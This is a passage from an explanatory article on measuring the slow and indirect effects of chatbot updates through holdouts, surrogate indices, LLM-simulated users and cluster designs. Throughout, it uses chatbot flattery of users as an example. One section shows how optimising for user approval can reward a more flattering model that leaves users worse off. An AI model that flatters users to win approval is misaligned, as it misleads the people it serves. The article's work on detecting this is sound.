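Some people delete their cookies, so the long-exposed group includes only users who kept theirs, and they may differ from other users. The team considered this unlikely to explain the results because it had run control comparisons in which no learning should appear, and had found that larger changes produced more learning.

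With a chatbot, the same design could show how much of a change in behaviour comes from users adapting to the model. Suppose the flattery rate is 12% under the old version, 13% among one-day users, who are using the new version for the first time, and 15.5% among people who have used it for two months. Then 1 point of the rise is immediate and 2.5 points come from changed prompts or stored memories. The company would have to start the one-day users in new conversations and delete the memories they accumulate that day. Otherwise, the pool would no longer represent people who have used only the old version.

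Simionato and colleagues get more precise estimates from the same data by also using groups that joined on other days. Users who joined on day 3 have had ten days of exposure by day 13, and the analyst can compare them with users who joined that day. In their simulations, averaging all such comparisons, with more weight on the precise ones, made the intervals half as wide as with cookie-cookie-day.

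They then fit the curve γ + αe^(−βt) to the effect over time and take γ, the level where it flattens out, as the long-term effect. This is risky when learning is slow. In the confident-errors example, the effect is 0 in the first week and −0.2% in the second. Curves that level off at −0.5% and at −2% can both pass through those points, so a two-week test can't distinguish a small lasting loss from one four times as large.

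### Twenty-one months of radio ads

This kind of slow learning does happen. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million listeners of the internet radio service Pandora, which ran from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora gave nine groups of about 1.8 million listeners different ad schedules and kept a control group of 18 million. The schedules had three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Advertisers didn't fill every slot, so the heaviest schedule delivered about 5.0 ads an hour and the lightest 2.7.

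In the final month, each additional ad per hour reduced listening time by 2.1% (95% interval about ±0.2 points). About 40% of the loss came from people who had stopped listening altogether, 42% from people listening on fewer days, and 18% from people listening for fewer hours per day. The split is less certain than the total, because the listeners who remained were probably less bothered by ads than those who left.

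The effect of ads on listening grew for 12 to 15 months before it levelled off. Hearing 1% more ads reduced listening by about 0.02% at the start and about 0.07% by the end. A test of a month or two would have found only about a third of the long-run effect, and would have needed nine times as many listeners to detect this smaller effect as to detect the full one.

*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment that covered more than seven million users over 18 months. As before, the effect on listening took over a year to settle, but the effect on the number of people who bought a subscription settled in under six months. How long a test should run therefore depends on the metric, and presumably on the change too. People may notice a worse answer sooner than a fourth ad per hour, but they may take longer to notice that a chatbot agrees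 with them too much.

### Holdouts that last for years

A company can also keep a holdout, a group of users who stay on the old version for months or years while everyone else gets the new one. When Twitter introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on timelines that showed posts from the accounts they followed in chronological order. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a 4% sample of everyone else.

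The main measure, amplification, was a behaviour metric because it described what the ranking algorithm showed people. It is how much larger a share of users a set of tweets reached in the ranked group than in the holdout, so 100% means twice the reach. Between April and August 2020, the algorithm amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than the largest left-wing one in six of the seven countries studied. In Canada, for example, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. The researchers found no evidence that the algorithm amplified the far left or far right more than moderates.

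Users in the holdout still saw posts that people with ranked timelines had shared, which probably made the measured differences too small. The ranking had also changed repeatedly since 2016, partly because Twitter used the holdout to improve it. The results therefore describe ranking as it was in 2020 and can't show which update caused the difference.

Since 2013, Facebook has kept a holdout of users who are assigned at sign-up and have never had the usual ads. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of 53,166 users with and without ads. The survey offered them money to give up Facebook for a month, with a small chance that the offer would be carried out. Users with ads had spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the preceding week, but the payment they required was not significantly different (a median of $31.04, compared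 with $31.95 for users without ads).

The survey covered only people who had used Facebook in the previous month, so it left out anyone whom ads had driven away. At Pandora, such people accounted for 40% of the loss. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner.

Both holdouts began before their users had encountered the feature, and taking a feature away later can give a different result. Gauthier, Hodler and Zhuravskaya randomly assigned active users of X (formerly Twitter) to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and moved towards more conservative opinions, but switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics Right* contrasts the experiment, which had nearly 5,000 participants, with a 2020 study in which turning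 off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes. Perhaps people keep the habits, opinions or followed accounts they picked up while the algorithm was on. Switching off a chatbot's memory for people who have relied on it for a year would likewise not show how memory affected them during that year.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI studied slow effects of chatbot use in a four-week randomized trial. They assigned 981 people to one of nine conditions, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

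The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have turned to the chatbot more. A trial could distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning some participants a daily limit.

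The March 2025 version estimated the conditions' effects while controlling for time spent with the chatbot. But an engaging voice may well change how long people talk, so this adjustment could remove part of the voice's effect. Adjusting for conversation length in an A/B test can cause the same problem.

The lack of significant effects doesn't rule out moderate ones. With about 327 people per mode, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.22 standard deviations, and with 109 in each of the nine conditions, it is about 0.38. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it also can't show whether using one makes people lonelier. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared a companion chatbot with a control condition, but had only 183 participants. With equal groups, it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.41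 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 1,600 people per arm at the end of the trial, or about 2,300 at the start if 30% dropped out.

### Keeping some users on an old model

A company that runs a chatbot has enough users for a much larger trial, but it may replace each version too soon. The four releases in OpenAI's study of simulated deployments came roughly two months apart. An effect that grew as slowly as Pandora's would still be growing when the company replaced the model that caused it. At that rate of release, a year-long holdout would measure the combined effect of about six releases.

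There are at least three kinds of holdout to choose from.

| Holdout | What its users get | What it can measure | What it can miss or distort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | The same old model for months | The cumulative effect of all later releases | Which release caused a change; effects among users who leave |
| Feature switched off | The current model without, say, memory | The long-term effect of that feature | Changes in the model itself, since both arms get them |
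| Delayed upgrade | Every release, but eight weeks late | Effects that appear within eight weeks | Slower effects, and gradual drift |

A frozen model is the only one of the three that can reveal gradual drift, such as the earlier example's rise in an unwanted behaviour from 1% to 1.4% of users over 20 releases. A group on a delayed upgrade would drift along with everyone else. When the other group has millions of users, almost all the noise comes from the frozen holdout, which then needs only about 8σ²/δ² users, half the usual number per arm. About 5,000 users would be enough to detect the full rise in the example if the labels were accurate and nobody left.

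People will leave the holdout, though, and some kinds of users will probably leave more than others. When a company announces a better model, the keenest users may open another account or go to a competitor. Serving an old model to a few thousand people also takes up hardware that a newer model could use. More seriously, the old model may lack safety fixes. It would have been hard to justify keeping anyone on the withdrawn GPT-4o update for a year to measure its effects on them. The company could add the fixes to the frozen model through filters or a new system prompt, but the holdout would then no longer have the original version.

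Some of this is avoidable, because a frozen model doesn't have to serve users. The company can store its weights and run it on current prompts in a shadow replay every few months, alongside the latest version. This would show how responses to a given prompt have drifted, at no risk to users. It would not measure what users have learned from the newer versions, including how they now write their prompts.

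A delayed upgrade can measure part of that learning without disadvantaging users much. The delayed group still gets every safety fix that doesn't depend on the new model, and waits only eight weeks for the rest. When it upgrades, both groups have the same version. In this post-period, any remaining difference between them comes from the other group's eight extra weeks with the new model. In the confident-errors example, about half of the eventual loss would have appeared within those eight weeks.

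Stored memories complicate the comparison because a different model version wrote each group's memories. After the upgrade, the groups could therefore get different replies even if the users had learned nothing. To separate the effects of memories and learning, the company could take a random half of each group and temporarily hide all memories saved since the test began. A difference that persists among those users must come from the users themselves or from the conversations they reopen. If it appears only among users whose recent memories are available, the memories are the more likely cause.

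## Can a quick signal stand in for a slow outcome?

A slow effect may take a year to show up in a holdout, and companies can rarely wait that long to decide on a launch. They therefore use surrogates, which are outcomes they can measure quickly in place of slower, more important ones. Medical researchers do the same when they measure whether a cancer drug shrinks tumours instead of waiting to see how long patients live. For a chatbot, ratings or return visits in the first week might stand in for whether people are better off six months later.

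### Prentice's condition

In 1989 Ross Prentice stated when a surrogate can fully replace the slow outcome. Among users with the same surrogate value and the same pre-test traits, the slow outcome must have the same distribution in both arms. This condition fails if the new version affects the outcome in any way other than through the surrogate.

Test scores may be a poor surrogate for adult earnings in a study of class size. As Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Surrogate Index*, smaller classes may also improve skills that the tests don't measure. Two pupils with equal scores could then earn different amounts as adults, depending on the size of their class.

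### Predicting the outcome from several early ones

A company can make the condition more plausible by using several early outcomes. Athey and colleagues combine them into a surrogate index, using two datasets. The experimental data include each user's arm and early outcomes S, but are too recent to include the long-term outcome Y. Older data from other users include both S and Y. Both datasets may also include traits X from before the test.

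1. In the older data, the analyst fits a model that predicts Y from S and X. Its prediction is the surrogate index, μ(S, X).
2. The analyst calculates the index for every user in the experiment.
3. The estimated long-term effect is the average index in the treatment arm minus the average in the control arm.

The justification starts with the true average of Y in the treatment arm, which equals the average of E[Y | S, X, treatment] over the users in that arm, where E means the expected value. By Prentice's condition, the arm makes no difference once S and X are known, so this is the average of E[Y | S, X]. If S and X also predict Y in the same way in the older data, it is the average of μ(S, X). The same steps apply to the control arm.

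If the model is linear and has no interactions, the analyst multiplies each short-term change by its coefficient and adds the results. Suppose that in the older data each extra active day in the first week predicts 12 more active days over six months, and each extra completed task predicts 2 more. A new version raises active days in the first week by 0.05 and completed tasks by 0.10. The predicted long-term effect is 12 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.8 more active days.

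The method assumes that the arms are comparable, which random assignment ensures. It also assumes that the early outcomes satisfy Prentice's condition and that they predict the long-term outcome in the same way in both sets of data. The analyst can't test Prentice's condition with these data, because no user's record contains the arm, the early outcomes and the long-term outcome together. Kallus and Mao (2020) say in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* that such strong conditions "almost always fail in practice".

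The assumptions behind a surrogate index, which predicts a long-term outcome from several early ones, can hold well enough for the index to be useful. Athey and colleagues tested one on a job-training experiment at four sites in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from early outcomes there and the link between early and late outcomes at the other three. With six quarters of data, the index came close to the direct estimate of the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller. The index is more precise because it leaves out later changes in employment that the early outcomes don't predict.

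The usual interval can make the index look more precise than it is because, as *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) notes, it treats the fitted model as exactly right. In the example above, suppose the rise of 0.05 active days has a standard error of 0.01, and the coefficient of 12 has a standard error of 3 because few users supplied the older data. The usual method gives that part of the prediction a standard error of 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 days. The coefficient's uncertainty adds a second component of 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 days, which raises the standard error to √(0.12² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.19 days. Long-term outcomes arrive first for users who enrolled early, and the analyst can use them to correct the predictions, as in prediction-powered inference.

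### Two hundred tests at Netflix

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examines how often a surrogate index would have led Netflix to the same decisions as a longer test. The study used 1,098 treatment arms from tests of personalization algorithms. The index used a metric's values on each of the first 14 days to predict the long-term outcome, which was the metric's daily average over 63 days.

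The two methods reached the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the arms that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also showed a significant improvement over 63 days. Using the index would have identified 65% of the arms with such an improvement, and would never have led Netflix to launch one that turned out significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that the missed improvements are acceptable because Netflix would need about one and a half times as many tests to make up for them, and two-week tests could allow up to four times as many.

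The 95% agreement is less impressive than it looks. About 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so a rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have been right that often. The figure also doesn't fit the paper's other numbers. About 86.5% of the index's results were not significant, 7.5 points more than for the direct measurements, so the two methods must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of arms, while 95% agreement would allow only 5%. Both methods also used the same people, and the first 14 days were part of the 63-day average, so chance differences between the arms in those two weeks affected both results and made them more likely to agree.

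*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that Netflix's experience is still typical. The paper draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants largely agreed that effects rarely change sign over time, and that it is often hard to find a better surrogate than the early value of the long-term metric itself. They also named exceptions, including changes to content quality.

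| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality signals, including one against clickbait, from some users' rankings | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above a holdout's after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent above the control arm's after a year |

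A new model version can change the quality of every reply, so it may be closer to these exceptions than to a typical Netflix test. How rare reversals appear also depends on how many experiments run long enough to show one. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that companies have few long experiments, and that checks of surrogates often lack the power to detect a violated assumption.

### Why correlation between users is not enough

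The surrogate index is fitted to differences between users, which have many causes besides the product. Suppose people who send one more message in their first week are active on two more days over the next six months, but only because people with more free time do more of both. If a new version ends its replies with a question and this gets each user to send one more message that week, the index will predict two more active days, although the version adds none.

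Adjusting for known differences between users may not solve this. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of Pandora's 21-month experiment in which several observational methods gave biased estimates of the long-term effect of ads, sometimes with the wrong sign. They also report that two companies found their observational indices useful for launch decisions, because a biased estimate can still have the right sign.

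Past experiments provide better evidence, because random assignment prevents free time from systematically favouring either arm. Each experiment measures effects on both the surrogate and the long-term outcome, so the analyst can fit a line across experiments instead of across users. According to Sigerson and colleagues, Tripuraneni and colleagues found at Google that early effects are usually a reasonable guide to at least the direction of long-term effects.

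Chance can still mislead, because the same users supply both measurements. If the treatment arm happens to get more active users, its early and late activity will both look better. Suppose the true effects on a surrogate have a standard deviation of 0.2% across experiments and are uncorrelated with the true effects on the outcome, so the surrogate is useless. Each measurement has a standard error of 0.4%, and the errors in the two measurements have a correlation of 0.7. The covariance of the measured effects is then 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.112, and the variance of the measured effects on the surrogate is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. The fitted slope is 0.112/0.20 = 0.56, so a 1% gain in the useless surrogate seems to predict a 0.56% gain in the outcome. Adding more experiments of the same size would make the slope estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

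The analyst can estimate the noise from the variation between users within each experiment and subtract it:

slope = (C − c)/(V − v).

Here C is the covariance between the measured effects on the two metrics, V is the variance of the measured effects on the surrogate, and c and v are the parts of C and V that come from noise. In the example, the corrected slope is (0.112 − 0.112)/(0.20 − 0.16) = 0. Another remedy is to split each experiment's users in half at random and measure the surrogate in one half and the outcome in the other, so the two measurements no longer share noise from the same users.

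Netflix combined several metrics into a new surrogate, using methods that Bibaut and colleagues had developed there for modelling treatment effects across past experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* describes how researchers then compared the new surrogate with the old one on 123 past tests, chosen because they resembled those Netflix planned to run. Netflix adopted the new surrogate and had calculated it for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

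Few companies can do the same. Sigerson and colleagues say doing so typically requires a large and representative collection of long experiments. A chatbot company that replaces its model every two months has few such experiments, and even a large collection helps only if it includes the kind of change the next version makes.

### A surrogate that had never failed

Suppose users' approval of a company's chatbot equals its usefulness plus its flattery, while their long-term benefit equals its usefulness minus its flattery. Suppose also that all the company's past tests changed only usefulness.

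| | Change in usefulness | Change in flattery | Change in approval | Change in long-term benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past test 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Past test 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Past test 3 | +3 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| New version | 0 | +2 | +2 | −2 |

In the past tests, each one-unit rise in approval came with a one-unit rise in benefit. The fitted slope is therefore 1, and the company predicts that the new version will raise benefit by 2 units, but the new version lowers it by 2. Correcting for shared noise doesn't change the prediction, because the example has no noise. More tests of usefulness wouldn't change it either, because they would also give a slope of 1.

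Approval fails Prentice's condition here. Benefit equals approval minus twice the flattery, so at the same level of approval, users of the more flattering version are worse off. If the company also measured flattery and knew this relationship, it would correctly predict 2 − 2 × 2 = −2. But it can't learn how much flattery reduces benefit from tests in which flattery never changed.

The company therefore needs long-term results from experiments that changed flattery. It could get them without making a model more flattering, by testing a less flattering version and following users for several months. If past tests had changed flattery and usefulness independently and by similar amounts, approval would have shown no correlation with benefit, and the company would have known not to rely on it. Until it has long-term results, a guardrail on flattery protects users better than a prediction based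 on approval.

### Predicting engagement before any user sees the model

A company can also look for a surrogate that it can measure before a live test. Copilot's offline scores did not reliably predict live results, but the teams had only 20 completed tests to compare. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta with much more data, consisting of 489 comparisons between a candidate and its control from 27 live experiments on a conversational assistant.

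Meta trained a classifier on logged conversations to predict whether a user would return for a new session within six hours. Before each experiment, the candidate and the control both answer a fixed set of 4,832 prompts from such conversations, and the classifier scores their replies. A formula fitted to earlier experiments turns the difference in scores into a predicted change in engagement. The formula also uses three other facts available before launch, including whether the candidate belongs to a higher, lower or equal capability tier. If the interval around the prediction includes zero, the system doesn't predict whether engagement will rise or fall.

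Li and colleagues compared these calls with the significant results of seven-day live tests. Their main measure, F1, is

2 × correct calls / (all calls + significant live results).

F1 is high only if most calls are correct and the system finds most of the real changes. The main test used 113 comparisons from eight experiments that ran after Meta froze the formula. The system called a change in 75 comparisons, and 58 of those calls matched one of the 68 significant live results, so F1 was 2 × 58/(75 + 68) = 81.1%. The classifier's score alone had an F1 of 34.3% and predicted the wrong direction 31 times, while the full system never did.

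| Models compared | Comparisons | F1, classifier alone | F1, full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different capability tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 97.1% |
| Same capability tier | 78 | 63.0% | 66.7% |
| All | 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% |

Almost all of the improvement came from comparisons between tiers, where the classifier usually favoured the wrong model and the formula corrected it. Within a tier, the full system's advantage was only 3.7 points, and its uncertainty range included zero. In the preceding batch of 90 comparisons, tier information accounted for the whole correction. The system made 12 calls on that batch's 68 comparisons within a tier, and no live test confirmed any of them.

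This matters because Meta uses the system to choose between training snapshots and between system prompts, and these candidates mostly belong to the same tier. A routine model update may involve the same kind of comparison. In a small study, F1 rose from 68.2% to 81.9% when a simulated user continued the conversation for three turns, but the gain was uncertain in a larger set of experiments.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the analysis, including the split by tier, after they knew the outcomes, although Meta computed every prediction before its experiment. They also note that many comparisons shared a control arm, so the 113 comparisons contain less evidence than 113 separate experiments would. The study included only candidates that reached a live test, so it can't show how many good candidates Meta would lose by using the system to screen them. Li and colleagues recommend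 using the system to decide what to test first, and leaving launch decisions to live experiments and human review.

Even a perfect version of this system would predict only engagement, which Li and colleagues write "is not user welfare." In the example with approval and flattery, a system trained to predict approval would correctly forecast a 2-unit rise in approval for the version that makes users worse off.

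### Replacing the users with language models

A more radical proposal is to use language models to simulate the users as well. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), a paper from Spotify, treats a simulated user's response as a surrogate for a real person's. The company can fit a calibration function that predicts human responses from simulated ones, apply it to both arms of a simulated experiment, and compare the averages, so the simulated responses don't have to match the human ones. As with the surrogate index, this assumes that the simulated response captures everything about the treatment that affects people, and that the calibration still holds in the new experiment.

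Language models also add randomness. If chance accounts for half the variance in the simulated responses, a linear calibration based on one response per case recovers half of the true effect. Averaging ten responses per case raises this to 10/11, or about 91%.

Persson and colleagues tested the method on headlines that the website Upworthy had shown to randomly assigned readers between 2013 and 2015. They selected 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. The language model GPT-4o mini predicted each headline's click-through rate ten times, and the researchers averaged the predictions.

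| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question on click-through rate (percentage points) | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | −0.116 | 100% |
| Language model, uncalibrated | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

With the last two methods, both forms of machine learning, the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. The paper describes this as closing the gap, although the estimates were still about a third too small.

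Headlines are also an unusually easy case. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* calls the data nearly ideal because the treatments are short texts of one kind, the outcome is a click, and language models were trained on a lot of writing about what makes headlines engaging. It also says that a calibration may stop working when a provider updates the language model.

Persson and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify the assumptions for a new kind of treatment without human outcomes. A company can check the calibration on past treatments and has reason to reject it if it fails, but passing doesn't show that it will work for a different kind of treatment. Simulated experiments are therefore hardest to justify for unfamiliar changes, where they would save the most. To estimate a long-term effect, the company would need two surrogates in a row, because simulated responses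 would stand in for early human responses, which would in turn stand in for later outcomes. An error in either step could make the estimate wrong.

Persson and colleagues suggest running a small pilot with real users and using its results to correct the simulated estimate. The pilot should be larger when a wrong launch would be costly or when the treatment is unlike past ones. Spotify also considers simulated responses useful for filtering out weak ideas before a live test and for reducing the variance of tests on real users.

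## Which effects stay hidden when users are assigned one by one?

Even a test on real users can give the wrong answer if those users affect one another. An ordinary A/B test relies on the assumption that each person's outcome depends only on the version they were assigned. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) traces this "no interference" assumption to a 1958 work by the statistician David Cox. The assumption is reasonable for a button colour but less safe for a language model, because people send its text to colleagues, merge its code into shared projects and wait for the same servers.

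### A gain in the test and a loss at launch

Suppose a new chatbot version writes more polished job applications. Each applicant who has it gains 0.1 points on some measure of success. But every applicant, with or without the new version, loses 0.3 points times the share of applicants who have it, because polish impresses employers less as it becomes common. The table shows outcomes relative to a world where nobody has the new version.

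| Share with the new version | Treatment arm | Control arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.097 | −0.003 | +0.1 |
| 50% | −0.05 | −0.15 | +0.1 |
| 90% | −0.17 | −0.27 | +0.1 |
| 100% | −0.20 | (empty) | (none) |

The test shows a gain of 0.1 however users are split between the arms, but a full launch leaves everyone 0.2 worse off. The loss affects both arms equally, so it cancels out when the analyst subtracts one arm's result from the other's.

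### Assigning whole clusters

The company can instead assign clusters, which are groups of people who mostly affect each other. If a fraction q of each person's loss comes from people in the same cluster, and the rest from the population at large, the test measures 0.1 − 0.3q. With perfectly separate clusters, it gives the correct −0.2. With q = 0.7 it gives −0.11, which has the right sign but is about half the size, and with q below a third it still shows a gain. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) explains that clustering works best when connections are tight within clusters and sparse between them. Each organisation is a natural cluster for business customers, and a region or a language might serve as one for consumers.

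Assigning whole clusters makes the estimate less precise, because users in a cluster resemble each other. The design effect applies to them as it does to one user's conversations. With 500 users per cluster and a correlation of 0.01 between them, the test needs about six times as many users as it would if they were assigned one by one.

In March 2019, Airbnb ran two kinds of test at once and measured both the bias from assigning listings separately and the precision lost by assigning them in clusters. Holtz and colleagues grouped 2.6 million listings into clusters that people tended to view in the same search session. They assigned each listing separately in a random quarter of the clusters and assigned whole clusters in the rest. Long-standing listings had a higher guest fee in the treatment arm than in the control arm.

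Listings with higher fees lost 0.345 bookings each compared with the control arm when listings were assigned one by one, and 0.277 when they were assigned by cluster. Guests put off by a treated listing's price probably booked a control listing nearby, so bookings lost by the treatment arm went to the control arm. The difference is 19.76% of the one-by-one estimate, give or take 9 percentage points. Holtz and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, since guests also compare listings from different clusters. The two estimates had similar standard errors (0.013 and 0.012), but the cluster design used three times as many listings.

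That fee change reached every long-standing listing. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, also covers a subtler change, a new algorithm for suggesting prices that hosts could ignore. The estimated loss was 0.106 bookings per listing when listings were assigned one by one and 0.051 when they were assigned in clusters. Interference may have doubled the apparent effect, but the difference was not significant even with 4.6 million listings, and the researchers estimated they would have needed about 3.45 times as many. A routine model update that slightly changes some replies is probably more like the new pricing algorithm than the fee change.

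### Alternating between versions

Some effects spread through the whole user base, so clusters can't contain them. A company can measure these with a switchback test like DoorDash's, choosing the version for each period at random. The test's precision depends on the number of assignments, as *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) points out. Daily assignment gives about 30 assignments a month, however many users the product has.

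Shorter periods give more assignments but worsen carryover, the effect of what happened under one version on outcomes under the next. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, study systems in which the influence of the past fades at a steady rate. The error of a standard switchback shrinks only as T^(−1/3) with carryover, where T is the length of the test, compared with T^(−1/2) without it. Halving the error therefore takes a test eight times as long rather than four. Discarding the data from a burn-in period after each switch almost restores the faster rate.

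Switchback experiments, which alternate all users between two versions of a model, work if the effects of one version fade soon after the switch. A queue of requests clears within minutes or hours, but users' habits and a chatbot's stored memories last much longer. A company can therefore use switchbacks to study server load but not users' growing dependence on the model.

### Varying the share of users who have the new version

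A two-stage design measures the interference itself. The company first assigns each group a share, such as one third or two thirds, and then gives the new version to that share of the group's members. If the groups don't affect each other, the results in the job-application example would be as follows.

| Share of the group treated | Treatment users | Control users | Difference within the group |
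|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Two thirds | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Within each group, users with the new version still do 0.1 points better than control users, the same misleading gain as before. But control users do 0.1 points worse in the groups where a higher share of users have the new version, although their own version is the same. Raising the share by a third lowers everyone's outcomes by 0.1, so raising it from zero to one should lower them by 0.3, and a full launch should change outcomes by 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2.

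Vaccine researchers use such designs because a vaccine can also protect the unvaccinated. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* distinguishes the direct effect on the person treated from the indirect effect on others in the group. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) provides tests for comparing control users. One checks whether the share of people treated makes no difference to any untreated person. Another checks whether the difference stays within a limit chosen beforehand, much like a non-inferiority margin.

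The extrapolation assumes that the harm rises linearly, and it magnifies noise. The overall averages in the two kinds of group differ by a third of the launch effect, so the analyst has to multiply the difference by three, which also triples its standard error. Matching the precision of a test that treats everyone or no one in each group would take about nine times as many groups. The design can also be less efficient than ordinary assignment if there is no interference. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) analyses this loss.

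Measuring indirect effects more precisely usually makes the estimate of the direct effect less precise. *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (2026) examines this trade-off using a study of cash transfers that treated between one third and two thirds of the villages in each group. An alternative design that increased the variance of the direct effect estimate by at most 25% would have raised the effective sample size for indirect effects by roughly 100% to 250%.

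### Text, code and servers that users share

The people who read a model's text are often not the people who asked for it. Suppose a new version drafts longer emails, and each email saves its sender three minutes but takes each of its five recipients one minute more to read. A test on senders would measure a saving of three minutes per email. The recipients lose five minutes in total, but they are spread across both arms, so their loss hardly affects the difference between the arms.

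Facebook found a similar gap when it tested a new way to reply to Stories, which are short-lived posts. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) reports that tests that assigned viewers individually showed more text replies and fewer emojis. These tests showed no effect on the people who posted the stories, because the posters got replies from viewers in both arms. A two-week test that assigned clusters of connected users gave significantly different results for every measure of the posters' activity.

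Programmers who share a codebase can affect each other in the same way. If a new coding assistant leaves subtle bugs, colleagues in the control arm spend time fixing them. The old model may also receive the new model's code as context and produce similar code, which would make the arms more alike. The Copilot tests tracked what each programmer accepted and kept, so they would have missed harm to colleagues' work. Assigning whole teams or repositories to one arm would measure more of this harm, although code also moves between repositories.

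When both arms of a test share servers, a slowdown caused by the new version can stay hidden. Suppose the servers can answer 100 messages a second and receive 80. In the simplest queueing model, the average delay is 1/(100 − 80) = 0.05 seconds. Now suppose a new version leads people to send 10% more messages. If half the users get it, 84 messages arrive each second and the delay rises by 25%, but it rises equally in both arms, so the test shows no difference in delay. At full launch, 88 messages arrive each second and the delay is 67% longer than before the test. If each arm had its own half of the servers, the delay would be 67% longer in the treatment arm than in the control arm, and the test would show the slowdown.

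Interference can also hide an improvement. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) describes experiments with Netflix on capping the data rate of video streams. Capping significantly reduced congestion, but ordinary A/B tests did not show this because capped and uncapped streams shared the same network links. The researchers measured the benefit by running different experiments on two links with similar traffic.

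This kind of interference depends on how busy the system is. *Late but Valuable* (2026) reports a small measurement on a single graphics processor running an 8-billion-parameter language model. No lasting queue formed with up to 56 simulated laboratories using it. Even when 56 requests arrived together, sharing the processor added well under five seconds of delay, the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a delay that matters in practice.

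### Learning from the other arm's users

Recommendation algorithms often keep learning during a test, and both arms may learn from the same logs. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. For example, a new algorithm might show people more recently published videos and so learn which ones are good. The old algorithm then learns this from the shared logs without having to try out the videos itself.

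A simplified version of their model shows how much a test can miss. Suppose that learning from the new algorithm's logs adds 6 points to either algorithm's performance, and learning from the old one's adds 2. At full launch, the new logs therefore add 4 points more than the old ones would. In an equal split with shared logs, each algorithm gains 3 points from one half of the data and 1 from the other, so the test shows no difference. If each algorithm learns only from its own half, the new one gains 3 points and the old one gains 1, so the test shows 2 of the 4 points. A test that assigns whole clusters of users with similar tastes shows 3 of the 4 if a quarter of the learning crosses between clusters.

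Brennan and colleagues also simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items. In the worst cases, an ordinary test exaggerated the rate at which people chose an algorithm's recommendations nearly tenfold. Separating the logs, separating both logs and items, and assigning clusters all reduced the error in the estimated effects, though clusters reduced it least in the main comparison. Both kinds of separation introduced a new error, because algorithms perform worse with less data or fewer items, and the drop may be larger for one algorithm than for the other.

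Brennan and colleagues' field evidence comes from a test that boosted recent content in some countries on a large recommender system, with 25% of the system in the treatment arm. In control countries, engagement with recent content rose more where people's viewing overlapped more with that of treated countries. This fits the theory, but they caution that a before-and-after comparison of countries is not fully rigorous evidence.

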